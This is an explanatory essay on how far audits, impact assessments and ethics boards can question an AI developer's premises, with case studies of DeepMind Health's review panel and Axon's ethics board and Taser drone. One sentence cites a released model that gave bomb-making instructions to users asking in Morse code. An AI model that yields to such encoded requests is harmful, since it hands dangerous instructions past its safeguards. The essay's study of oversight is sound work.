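# Whether reviews of AI deployments can question a developer's premises

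## What a review examines and what it takes for granted

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face several kinds of review. Staff may test a model before release, an ethics board may discuss a planned product, an outside firm may audit a safety policy, or a regulator may require an assessment of the likely effects on the public. In an audit, a reviewer checks claims or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. An impact assessment is a structured account of a project's likely effects on people, which a company or agency usually writes before the project goes ahead.

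Every review of an AI deployment starts from premises, which are the matters the developer takes as settled before the review begins. For example, an engineer who tests whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests does not normally ask whether the company should sell it. Whether a reviewer can question premises, and what happens to one who does, depends largely on how the company or the law has set up the review.

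### Three objects of review

An invented example shows the different things a reviewer might examine. A company sells schools a chatbot that tutors pupils in mathematics. Schools pay by the minute, so the company earns more the longer pupils talk to the chatbot. A content filter is meant to block sexual material, violence and advice on self-harm.

A reviewer could ask whether the filter works. She would enter a few thousand forbidden requests, count the failures and check whether anyone at the company reads the logs. She would then be examining how the company builds, tests, guards and monitors the system, while taking the system's purpose as given.

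She could also ask whether the company should aim to be paid by the minute. Human tutors hope to become unnecessary, but this company loses money whenever a pupil understands fractions quickly, and even a flawless filter would not change that. Her question would be about the deployment goal, meaning what a particular product or release is for, whom it serves and how it earns money.

Or she could ask whether the company should sell to children at all. That question concerns more than the tutor, because the same decision underlies the reading app and the homework helper that the company plans for next year. A strategic commitment is a company-level decision of this kind, one that underlies many products. For a frontier developer (a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability), the decision to build the most capable models is a strategic commitment.

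Deployment goals and strategic commitments are both premises, but the line between premises and implementation is not always sharp. Suppose a reviewer recommends that a chatbot end every session after thirty minutes. This is nominally a safeguard, and so a matter of implementation, but it also caps the company's revenue. A company that accepts every recommendation about the chatbot's filter may well refuse this one and tell the reviewer that pricing is outside the scope of her review.

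### Verification and validation

Engineers have long used the terms "verification" and "validation" for part of this distinction. The software engineer Barry Boehm published an article on the subject in *IEEE Software* in 1984, and lecture slides from UC Irvine summarize it as two questions. For verification, the question is "Am I building the product right?", and for validation, it is "Am I building the right product?" The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, written about the Space Shuttle's software, makes much the same distinction. Verification proves that the software matches its specification, and validation proves that the system meets its operational goals.

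Engineers at NASA, the US space agency, verify a product by checking it against each "shall" statement in an approved list of requirements. They validate it by trying it under realistic conditions with typical users, to see whether it does what it was intended to do and meets the expectations of the customer and other stakeholders. Under the agency's guidance, they should keep asking whether they are building the right product, above all in the earliest phases, when changing direction still costs little.

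Verifying the tutoring chatbot would mean checking that its filter blocks each category listed in the specification. Validating it would mean testing in a real classroom whether thirteen-year-olds learn any algebra from it. If they chat for hours and learn nothing, the chatbot has failed validation even though it matches its specification, so validation can expose a bad deployment goal.

Validation can question a developer's premises only if the standard the validators use allows it. NASA's validators work from a concept of operations, a document describing how people will use the system, and from the expectations of customers and stakeholders, but somebody has already chosen who the customers are. If a school wants quiet, occupied pupils and the company supplying its chatbot wants more minutes of use, a chatbot that holds children's attention all afternoon satisfies both. Boehm's slogan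 describes validation as checking that the right product is being built, but his formal definition on the same slides is narrower and covers only evaluating finished software for compliance with its requirements.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research aims from a conference of more than 100 participants, sets a wider standard. It defines validation as ensuring that the specification and the final system meet the needs of "the user, developer, or society". Because society is included, a validator would have grounds to object to payment by the minute. But validators still examine one system at a time. They could approve the tutor, the reading app, and the homework helper, each on good evidence, without anyone having to ask whether the company should be selling to children.

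### The standard an audit measures against

Most accounts of AI auditing are closer to verification than to validation. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as a comparison between a product's actual behaviour and clearly stated expectations, standards and claims. It adds that an audit's scope does not always allow open-ended reflection on the consequences of deployment. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes a functional audit as checking whether a system keeps performing reliably "as intended" after release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors can confirm developers' evaluations or claims. Even an ethical audit, as described in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), measures the system against a published set of principles. One practical reason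 for this narrow scope is that auditors with a vague question tend to return findings that nobody can enforce.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a much broader audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their auditors would examine the whole company, including the systems it uses only internally and how it makes decisions about safety. They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", which include addiction to AI. Auditors with that brief could report that pupils use the tutoring chatbot compulsively. But they would judge the company by its stated safety and security policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. If none of those forbids charging by the minute, the auditors probably wouldn't report the pricing itself as a finding.

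A few designs do include the deployment goal. In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) propose "functionality audits", in which auditors check whether an application's intended purpose is itself legal and ethical. If it is not, they write, the application's performance is irrelevant and it does not belong on the market. The tutoring company would have to defend its pricing before anyone tested its filter. However, the blueprint's separate "governance audit" of developers as organisations lists procedures, accountability structures and quality management, but not strategy. Impact assessments can also be more open, and Raji and colleagues note that they tend to include reflection on the trade-offs behind a release, though usually the assessed organisation carries them out itself.

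A good result on a narrow question can also protect a premise that nobody examined. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, as measured by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that this figure did not address the ethical and legal objections to how Clearview had obtained its face data, over which it faced legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union.

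### Factual and evaluative premises

Some premises are factual, such as "this chatbot cannot give a child instructions for self-harm" or "pupils who spend longer with it learn more". Others are evaluative, such as "a tutor that keeps pupils talking is worth having". Factual premises are easier for reviewers to question, because evidence can count against them.

Even a thousand clean tests do not establish that a model cannot do something, since one failure is enough to refute the claim. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, tests as of 2025 were not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. A reviewer's report that no such capability was found is therefore a weaker claim than a developer's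 statement that the model has none.

Evaluative premises raise a different difficulty. The same document calls disagreement between people over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", and cites voting as one way institutions manage such disagreements without ending them. Mökander and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, where gathering more personal data may make a system less racially biased but also reduce privacy. A reviewer can measure the size of each effect but cannot determine by measurement which matters more.

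Reviewers may come to focus on what they can count. Raji and colleagues cite criticism of Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue for promoting work on fairness while diverting attention from privacy, misinformation and whether the product was valid at all.

Many premises combine a factual claim with a value judgement, and a reviewer can test the factual part. Charging by the minute, for example, rests partly on the claim that more minutes bring more learning, which a classroom trial could test, and partly on the judgement that a company may profit from holding a child's attention. If the trial finds no gain, the developer loses its best argument for the pricing, even if no one has disputed the value judgement.

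### Who does the reviewing

Review by the developer's own staff or board is internal. Review by people outside the company is external, whether or not the company invited them. Raji and colleagues draw the line more strictly and count as external only those with no employment or contractual tie to the company. The main kinds of reviewer are these:

- Product safety staff test a system and build its safeguards, usually on the same timetable as the people who want to release it.
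- Internal auditors check whether the company follows its own rules, and report to someone other than the managers they check.
- A board committee is a group of the company's directors, who can question strategy and, with the rest of the board, replace the chief executive.
- An advisory council consists of outside experts whom the company appoints to give advice.
- A commissioned outside reviewer examines a product or practice under a contract with the company.
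- An uninvited critic, such as a journalist, academic or campaign group, works from public evidence, leaks or independent tests.
- A public authority acts under a law, which may let it demand documents or forbid a sale.

### Four conditions for an effective review

The terms of a review matter more than whether the reviewer is called a third party. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields as different as company accounts, organic food and nursing homes. They concluded that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" (a company's audit of itself) if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine and see, and faces little follow-up. A review therefore needs a mandate, access, independence and consequences, and the tutoring company can defeat it by withholding any one of these.

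A reviewer's mandate is the set of questions the reviewer has authority to ask. Suppose the company hires a testing firm under a contract that covers only the filter. The testers notice that whenever a pupil types goodbye, the chatbot coaxes the pupil to stay. The contract doesn't cover that observation, so the testers leave it out, and the company puts their favourable report on the filter in its sales brochure. In a milder case, according to Raji and colleagues, the auditors of Pymetrics, another seller of hiring software, adopted a "cooperative audit" that let the company help frame their questions.

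Access means the non-public information, systems and staff that a reviewer can reach. A professor with full authority to examine the pricing, but only an ordinary pupil's account, could test the filter but could not see the sales contracts, the data on whether long sessions help, or the email in which a manager set a target for session length. Mökander and colleagues think that standard access, the kind any customer's software has, should usually be enough to audit an application for legal compliance. Reviewers need other evidence to examine a developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to governance records and interviews with staff as well as the insides of models, and the records and interviews probably matter most for a question about strategy.

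Independence is the degree to which a reviewer's pay, post, access and right to publish are safe from the party under review. A consultant might have seen everything and be free to ask anything, but hope to win the contract for the reading app next year. She might write in her draft that the company should stop charging by the minute, then soften this in the final version to say that it could explore alternative pricing models. Raji and colleagues cite experimental evidence that money has this kind of effect. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the firm under audit.

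The National Academies divide independence into technical, managerial and financial parts, and a reviewer can have one without another. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle program, but part of the money for its safety work came from that program. Managerial independence, on this account, also includes the freedom to decide which parts of a system to examine, so a company that writes the reviewer's mandate takes away some of the reviewer's independence. But in the US Air Force's experience, the farther a review team was from the developers' daily work, the later its findings reached them.

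Consequence is what must happen after an adverse finding, which may be nothing, a public answer, a delay or a veto. The tutoring company might appoint an advisory council, show it every document and leave it free to publish. But if the council bluntly advised against payment by the minute, the chief executive could still ignore the advice and launch on schedule.

*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) describes eight internal boards, using details from people who work with AI. Three of the eight had no decision power. According to *AI auditing* (2024), it is fairly uncommon for an AI audit study to lead to a recall, a redesign, a ban or a change of policy. Raji and colleagues sound more hopeful, and list moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and withdrawn products that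 followed outside scrutiny. Some of that scrutiny came from journalists and academics with no formal power over the companies. The two accounts are compatible if the famous successes are exceptions.

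## DeepMind Health's independent reviewers, 2016 to 2018

DeepMind is a London AI company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. In February 2016 it founded a division, DeepMind Health, to work with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It announced at the same time that nine outside reviewers would scrutinise the division's work.

DeepMind already had one hospital partner, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust. In late 2015 the trust had sent it five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients to test an app called Streams. The app alerted doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury, using a standard NHS formula and no AI. The agreement covering the records was with Google's UK company. After criticism in *New Scientist* and elsewhere in 2016, DeepMind and the Royal Free replaced that agreement.

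### An open brief

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, picked the reviewers. He had not known any of them beforehand, and he said he wanted people who would "yell at us". They included the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge, the professor of renal medicine Donal O'Donoghue, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament whom the others elected as chair. None of them signed a non-disclosure agreement, although Suleyman admitted the company's lawyers had needed some persuading.

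According to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), the reviewers chose their own subjects and timetable and could speak to the press whenever they wished. They were unpaid, but they had £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without the company's approval. When they spent £59,315, the company covered the difference. Their only duty was to publish an annual report. Huppert recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies* that the company had no say in what they wrote. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies with sensitive data to follow DeepMind's example.

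### The security audit and the legal opinion

In their first year the reviewers mostly examined implementation. They hired a security firm, First Base Technologies, which spent two weeks examining the app, its connections to other systems, the data centre and the way DeepMind's engineers wrote software. The firm found 11 vulnerabilities, 10 of low severity and 1 of medium, and the panel published its reports. Huppert later asked Microsoft Health whether it would allow the same, and the company replied that it had no need to because it knew its software was secure.

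The panel also commissioned a legal opinion from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve. The main question was whether DeepMind Health had been a data controller, which decides how to use personal data, or a data processor, which handles it on a controller's instructions. Wainman concluded that DeepMind Health had been only a processor and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts or breached confidence. On that view, any breach of data protection law during the testing was the Royal Free's responsibility.

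In the same week of July 2017, the Information Commissioner, who enforces UK data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. She too treated DeepMind as a processor. In 2018, a law firm's audit for the Royal Free found the hospital's use of Streams lawful, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind Health must be transparent to gain public trust, review finds*. The commissioner's office would not endorse the audit and reserved its position on medical confidentiality.

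Wainman's opinion covered whether DeepMind Health had broken the law, but not why the company had wanted 1.6 million records. Journalists asked about that when the panel presented its report. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* quotes Huppert's "interpretation" that DeepMind had meant to apply AI to the NHS and stepped back when it found the data in poor shape. Burbidge then conceded that the panel had not talked to DeepMind about how its aims at the Royal Free had changed. She had also suggested at the briefing that Streams used a kind of AI, which the company had to correct. The reviewers were entitled to ask about the original deployment goal but had not done so in a year of work.

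### The business model

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel was more ambitious in its second report (2018), which considered whether the company was picking medical problems because they mattered or because they were easy or profitable. The panel was satisfied that DeepMind picked them because they mattered, and gave the example of a project on reading mammograms, for which the NHS was badly short of radiologists. According to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018), the panel also wanted to know how DeepMind would eventually make a profit, since the published contracts showed that it had done most of its NHS work for free.

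The reviewers saw no sign that the company meant to sell patient data or use it for advertising, and the contracts they had read restricted how the data could be used. DeepMind Health might instead use its NHS experience to earn money abroad, build up the DeepMind or Alphabet brand, or bring customers to other Google services such as cloud storage. It might even be a charitable venture. The reviewers had discussed the company's unfinished plans with it in detail, but they left it to the company to make them public. They did not believe the company had a hidden agenda, but they warned that people would suspect one if it did not publish its plans.

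A second worry was that hospitals might become so dependent on DeepMind Health's software that they could not leave when it stopped being good value. The panel was fairly reassured, because the company had adopted an open standard for exchanging health data and planned to build Streams from modules that a hospital could swap for a competitor's. Huppert still told Bloomberg that the NHS needed to know the pricing as soon as possible, in case it got locked into a system it could not afford.

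The panel was least comfortable about DeepMind Health's promises. The company had made commitments that went beyond the law, and the reviewers asked whether Alphabet could order it to break them, or whether a new chief executive could drop them. DeepMind's website said that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but the mammogram project was going to use a Google cloud service. Although the panel accepted that there were good security reasons for this, it said the company should explain what "connected" meant. Suleyman had given Huppert assurances about independence from Alphabet, and Huppert wanted them in a binding public form that would still hold if Suleyman left. Privacy International's *DeepMind ethics panel warns of potential for Alphabet monetisation demands*, which summarises a Financial Times report, adds that he wanted DeepMind to commit to making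 either no profit or a reasonable one. He feared that Alphabet might otherwise push it to use its access to data for monopolistic profits.

The panel made three recommendations on the business model:

- DeepMind Health should be transparent about its business model.
- It should specify exactly how it would work with other parts of Alphabet, and what data it could ever transfer to them.
- It should look for ways to make its public commitments reliable, even where they were not legally binding, if its leadership changed or its owners decided otherwise.

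All of these concern premises, both the deployment goal of products such as Streams and the strategic commitments of the company behind them. They are also cautious, since the panel asked for disclosure and lasting promises but did not suggest that an Alphabet company should not work with hospital data at all.

Alongside their recommendations, the reviewers published 12 principles by which they meant to judge the company every year. Nine concern conduct: obeying the letter and spirit of the law, protecting privacy, keeping data secure, being transparent, designing products that make it easy for staff to do the right thing, producing evidence that they work, involving patients and the public, treating employees well, and letting staff raise concerns without fear. The other three concern the business model. The company should promote competition, avoid extracting excessive profits from the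 public sector, and ensure that the patients and health services that supply data benefit from it.

DeepMind Health agreed to the panel's use of the principles and assessed itself in writing against each. On profit, it said it would charge hospitals a fair fee in the near term, tie payments to better outcomes where possible, and reinvest its profits in its mission. Its formal response to the report was vaguer. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the company was still developing its longer-term business model and would share its ideas "once they're further ahead". He also promised more clarity about the contracts that bound it to use patient data only on hospitals' instructions. He did not say how its voluntary commitments would survive a new chief executive or an order from Alphabet.

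### The move to Google

Five months later, on 13 November 2018, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. It did not mention the panel. The Financial Times reported, in an article republished by the trade body BIIA, that the panel would end. A company spokesperson said the panel had been a governance structure for a UK entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort.

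Julia Powles, a research fellow at New York University Law School, told the newspaper that DeepMind had promised for two years never to connect people's health data with Google, and that such a promise meant nothing without a contract. Huppert, who had stepped down as chair by then, was calmer and pointed out that the data remained under the hospitals' strict control.

They were talking about different protections, contracts and voluntary arrangements, and the transfer tested both. The contracts held up reasonably well. DeepMind (2019) said that it had given its partners time to choose whether to continue, and Silicon UK's *Google Completes Integration of DeepMind Health* reports that five NHS trusts moved their agreements to Google while Yeovil District Hospital declined, citing need rather than privacy. The voluntary arrangements did not survive, although the panel had planned to assess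 the company against the 12 principles every year. According to Huppert, neither Google Health nor the research group that stayed at DeepMind adopted an equivalent review. The panel had pointed out this weakness in June.

The reviewers had feared that hospitals would be unable to leave their supplier, but at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust it was the supplier that withdrew. The trust's *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care* records that Google Health told the trust it planned to decommission Streams, and that the trust stopped using the app at the end of July 2021.

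Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, from April 2019, summarises a Wall Street Journal article reporting that panel members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Google had discussed restructuring the panel before deciding to end it. Huppert remembers the panel's work more warmly and says the reviewers had access to any information they wanted except confidential patient data. Both accounts may be right if the information members lacked was Alphabet's.

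### Freedom to publish and access to strategy

Huppert does describe one limit of that kind. The reviewers had a right to hear about anything inside DeepMind Health, but because they had no confidentiality clauses, nobody could tell them about matters "at the Alphabet level" that required a non-disclosure agreement for other reasons. They could ask in public whether Alphabet would override DeepMind Health, but the people best placed to answer could not speak to them freely. If Alphabet was already discussing the move to Google in June 2018, it had a good reason to keep the news from a panel that was free to publish it.

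The lack of confidentiality clauses caused much less difficulty inside DeepMind Health. The company trusted the reviewers to be discreet, so it let them read unredacted contracts and discussed unsettled pricing with them. Suleyman had chosen them for their integrity and wanted the experiment to work. Alphabet had less reason to rely on their discretion, and may have been unable to where it owed confidentiality to other parties.

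If the reviewers had signed an agreement with Alphabet, they might have heard about the transfer in advance, but they could not have told the public. They could have published only a conclusion, such as that they no longer considered the company's promises secure, and asked readers to take it on trust. But they had little public trust. Huppert thinks journalists were so used to sanitised reports that they sometimes treated the panel's criticisms as hints of something worse, and he asks why the public should have accepted the reviewers as its proxies. Keeping Alphabet's secrets would have made both problems worse.

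Some arrangements fall between the two. A company could show reviewers its plans on condition that they say nothing until a fixed date, or it could black out certain passages and leave the conclusions alone. METR, which evaluates AI models, later accepted redactions in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. How much a reviewer gives up by refusing confidentiality depends on the question. The panel lost almost nothing when the question was whether the app was secure, since DeepMind Health held all the evidence, but it lost much more when the question was what the owner intended. The reviewers needed no secret documents to see that Alphabet could override its subsidiary, but inside knowledge might have helped them judge how soon that was likely to matter.

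### The panel's terms in practice

Few reviewers of a company get a mandate as broad as this panel's. It covered premises as well as implementation, and the reviewers used it in 2018. But their mandate and access were limited to DeepMind Health, while Alphabet controlled the decisions that would settle their questions about the business model.

The company had no duty to act on the reviewers' findings, though it often did. In its reply to the 2017 report, DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), it promised to publish all future NHS contracts and address every security flaw. By 2018 it had added a warning to Streams for a lost signal and replaced an ambiguous yes/no button for responding to alerts. It had also expanded its work with patients, which the panel called the most radical transformation since its first report. None of these changes altered the company's commercial aims.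 When the panel's doubts about Alphabet went unresolved, no contract had to be delayed and no outside body could demand an answer.

The reviewers' right to publish was strong, but their appointments gave them less independence. The terms they agreed in 2018 weakened the right to publish only slightly, by adding a request for five working days' notice of anything they published outside the annual report. They had asked for three-year appointments but got less secure one-year appointments, with a suggested maximum of three years. Suleyman, as DeepMind's head of applied AI, had the final say on new members.

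Each reviewer was also to receive £6,157 a year from the company, the same as a non-executive director of an NHS body. The panel had considered asking a foundation to pay instead, which it thought would be more independent, but worried that people would ask why a third party should save DeepMind money. A payment of that size probably threatened the reviewers' independence less than the company's power to end the panel did.

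Google also used this power to end a council of its own. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, announced on 26 March 2019 that the council would advise the company on ethical questions. Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that one of its eight members soon declined to serve and that Google staff petitioned against another. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, whereas DeepMind Health's reviewers had lasted about two and a half years and published two reports.

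## Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon Enterprise, a US company called Taser until 2017, sells electric-shock weapons, body cameras and software for storing evidence, mostly to police forces. A Taser fires barbed probes whose current makes a person's muscles contract. Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023) report in *Axon’s Project ION* that about 94% of American police agencies issue Tasers.

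In 2018 Axon founded an AI Ethics Board of outside experts. The board could only advise, like the well-being council that OpenAI later created. Axon still gave up two products after the board objected to them. In 2022 Axon and the board fell out over a drone armed with a Taser.

### The board's terms

Axon chose the ethics board's first members, who then suggested others. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists 11 members, with backgrounds in AI, privacy, civil liberties and policing. By 2022 there were 12, including Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University and at one time the board's chair, and Miles Brundage of OpenAI. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some refused the fee or gave it away. It also paid $20,000 to Friedman's Policing Project, a centre at the university,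 to help staff the board and prepare its report.

Unlike DeepMind Health's reviewers, the board's members signed non-disclosure agreements. They could not discuss a product until Axon made it public, and if Axon dropped the product, they had to keep what they knew to themselves. In return, they saw plans early. In 2019 they said Axon had given them all the information they asked for.

The board had a broad mandate. It did not formally approve products, but Axon promised to discuss any ethically risky one with it before launch. The board's evaluation method started with the problem a product was supposed to solve, and an evaluation could end there if members found no real benefit. The board also told Axon, unasked, that its true customer was the community and not the police agency that paid, which challenged a strategic commitment behind everything the company sold. Axon responded by setting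 up a Community Advisory Coalition, but Friedman later told MPR News, in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, that changing the company's thinking on this had been "a painful struggle".

### Two products Axon gave up

The board's first big subject was facial recognition on body cameras. It deliberately considered three of the milder uses: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. All three proved more complicated than the members had expected. They recommended that Axon develop no face-matching products, and in 2019 Axon agreed to keep the technology off its body cameras.

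The board advised Axon to abandon a product, which goes well beyond asking for a better one. But its main reason was that facial recognition was not reliable enough and worked less well on women and people of color. It left open whether the technology could ever be justified on a body camera, and said it would return to that question once accuracy improved. Friedman told the New York Times, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*, that until the accuracy was fixed "we don't need to say another word".

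Other critics objected to the purpose itself. In 2018 a coalition of civil rights groups told the board that real-time facial recognition on body cameras was categorically unethical and that no safeguard could make it marketable. Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* argues that the police would turn a tool for holding officers to account into one for mass surveillance. More accurate software could eventually resolve the board's objection, but not this one.

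The second product was software for collecting data from social media sites. Axon withdrew it after the board objected, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The statement does not give the board's reasons, but the members again opposed the product as a whole.

### The vote on a pilot

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. Axon originally proposed that police use the drone where an officer might otherwise fire a gun, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022). A hand-held Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often turn to firearms.

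Several members thought that some uses, such as crowd control at protests and border patrol, deserved no further consideration. With Axon's agreement, the board confined its review to the use it found most persuasive, in which an officer would be in danger if he came close enough to use an ordinary Taser. It deliberated for more than a year. First it drafted the strictest safeguards it could think of, and then it voted on whether Axon should run a pilot with all of them in place. The members knew that Axon might go ahead whatever they said, so the safeguards were also their conditions in case it did. Among them were these:

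- A human would decide on every shot, and the drone would never carry a lethal weapon.
- The Taser would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it complied with the law and the agency's policy.
- An officer would be at the scene, normally with both the drone and the suspect in sight.
- Local legislators would have to authorise the drone before police could use it.
- The public would get video and a report on each use.
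- Axon would vet its customers and disable the drones of any that misused them.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. The minority pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities.

The eight also took seriously the possibility that the weapon would save lives, but they objected to the people who would use it. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and many enforce their own rules on the use of force poorly. Courts often shield officers from lawsuits, and officers fired for misconduct by one agency often find work at another, so even if Axon vetted agencies carefully, it would not know who was flying its drones. Some members also feared that spending on weapons would crowd out alternatives to sending police.

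A better design could not have won over the majority, since the vote assumed that Axon would adopt every safeguard. The majority rejected a deployment goal because of the state of American policing, which Axon could not change and on which its whole business depended.

The board also tried to test whether police who have Tasers use guns less, a factual premise behind the drone. At the members' request, Axon paid for a review of the research, which found only three studies able to show cause and effect. In Chicago, officers with Tasers used force 10% more often overall and fired their guns no less often, although the use of force fell after Axon changed its training. In a British study, the use of force rose by 23% on shifts with Tasers, but the more aggressive officers may have been the first to get them. A third study, in Las Vegas, found that officers chose Tasers over more serious force,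 but only in a training exercise where nobody was in danger. The review is dated December 2022, so the board had voted without the finished version.

### Drones in schools

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Barrett (2022) describes the plan in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*. The drones would sit in school ceilings, inside cases resembling smoke detectors, until a teacher pressed a panic button and a trained pilot took control remotely. If the Taser failed, the pilot could ram the attacker with the drone.

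Smith had proposed the idea in a 2019 book, and the board had discussed it briefly. But Axon had never asked the board to evaluate it, and told members about the announcement only shortly beforehand. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, Friedman recalls that he "begged" Smith to consult the board before the announcement.

Smith said he was "catastrophically disappointed" that police in Uvalde had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter at the time was another person with a gun, and he compared the drones to fire sprinklers. He denied that Axon was exploiting the tragedy and said he wanted to start a public conversation. Friedman replied that Axon would not have a product for a couple of years, so it had time to listen to its board first.

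The members also had practical doubts. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and Axon later suggested cutting openings in every school door so the drones could get through. The plan also depended on networks of cameras in schools, although the board had warned the company for years against constant real-time surveillance.

Axon paused the project on 5 June. The next day nine of the 12 members announced their resignations, saying they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Smith evidently knew by the time of the pause that they were leaving. He called it unfortunate that they had withdrawn before Axon could address their technical questions. The board disbanded soon afterwards.

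### Changing the use after the review

A developer can escape an adverse review by keeping the device and changing its purpose. The board had voted on police officers using the drone when facing an armed person at close range, but Axon announced a drone for schools. Members who had rejected the most persuasive use, even with ideal safeguards, were unlikely to approve this one. But they had made no finding on schools, and some of their conditions did not fit the new proposal. For example, they had wanted an officer at the scene, whereas Axon now proposed a remote pilot.

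The board had chosen a single use, which made its question precise enough to vote on but limited its answer to that use. A vote on armed police drones in general would have been harder to get around, but probably also harder to win or justify, because the members disagreed about how much good such drones might do in different countries.

The ex-members accuse Axon of breaking its promise to consult them, and the wording of the promise favors them. Axon had promised a discussion before launch, but the promise also covered any risky application that it was "considering". Smith could answer that he had announced only the start of development, but that addresses only the part about launch. Axon had not agreed to any penalty for breaking the promise.

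In its 2019 report, the board had worried about a similar problem with customers, that police would buy facial recognition for one purpose and use it for another. It asked Axon to build products with only a limited range of functions. The board had no equivalent protection against Axon itself. One remedy would be to require a new review for every new use, but somebody other than the developer would have to decide what counts as new.

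### Resignation as a sanction

The vote in May did not stop Axon, but the company paused the project within days of announcing it, as most of the board resigned. Smith attributed the pause to the public discussion of the plan, and the press coverage may have mattered as much as the resignations. Even so, an advisory board's main influence over a company comes from its members' reputations, and nine members resigning together made news, which the unpublished vote had not.

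The nine members could resign only once. They wrote in their statement that the board had given them an unusual view of what police suppliers were thinking of building, and they lost that view by leaving. Their agreements with Axon also still bound them. Friedman and colleagues' account of the ION review, published in January 2023, used only product information that Axon had already made public. If the nine had stayed, they could have kept reading Axon's plans, but the company could also have kept citing a board whose advice it had bypassed.

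The threat of resignation may have some influence before anyone resigns, and might help explain why Axon gave way on facial recognition and the social media tool. It works only while the company values its public association with the board members more than the disputed product.

### A new council and a larger drone business

Axon replaced the board within three months. On 1 September 2022, it announced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders in a press release (TMCnet, 2022). Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led it. The Markup also found no public reports or operating principles for the council on Axon's website, and the company would not make members available for interview. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* has since offered a year-end report for 2023. It says the council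 evaluates only a limited number of early-stage products each year.

Axon continued to explore armed drones. In July 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. That year a foundation that held Axon shares proposed that the company stop developing Taser drones. Axon replied that police could have used such a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it had analysed, but it did not share the analysis when The Markup asked for it. Axon also said it had no Taser drone for sale and was still exploring the concept.

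Axon's business in other drones has grown much larger since then. Roebuck (2026), in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*, reports a $1.2 billion deal covering sales of the American company Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada. *Connected for Safety* (2026), an Axon press release from November, lists Tasers and drones among the company's products but mentions no drone that carries a Taser.

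### Facial recognition returns

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing facial recognition on Axon body cameras. An Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado says about 50 officers took part and that the software compared faces with lists of roughly 7,000 people. Trained staff reviewed the matches later, so officers did not learn of them on the spot.

Smith defends the trial in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025). He writes that Axon had said "not yet" in 2019, that the technology has become much more accurate, and that the trial is field research, not a product launch. Axon would tune the system to avoid naming the wrong person, even if it missed some people on the lists. He adds that the company is proceeding with "insights" from its new council, but does not say what the council advised.

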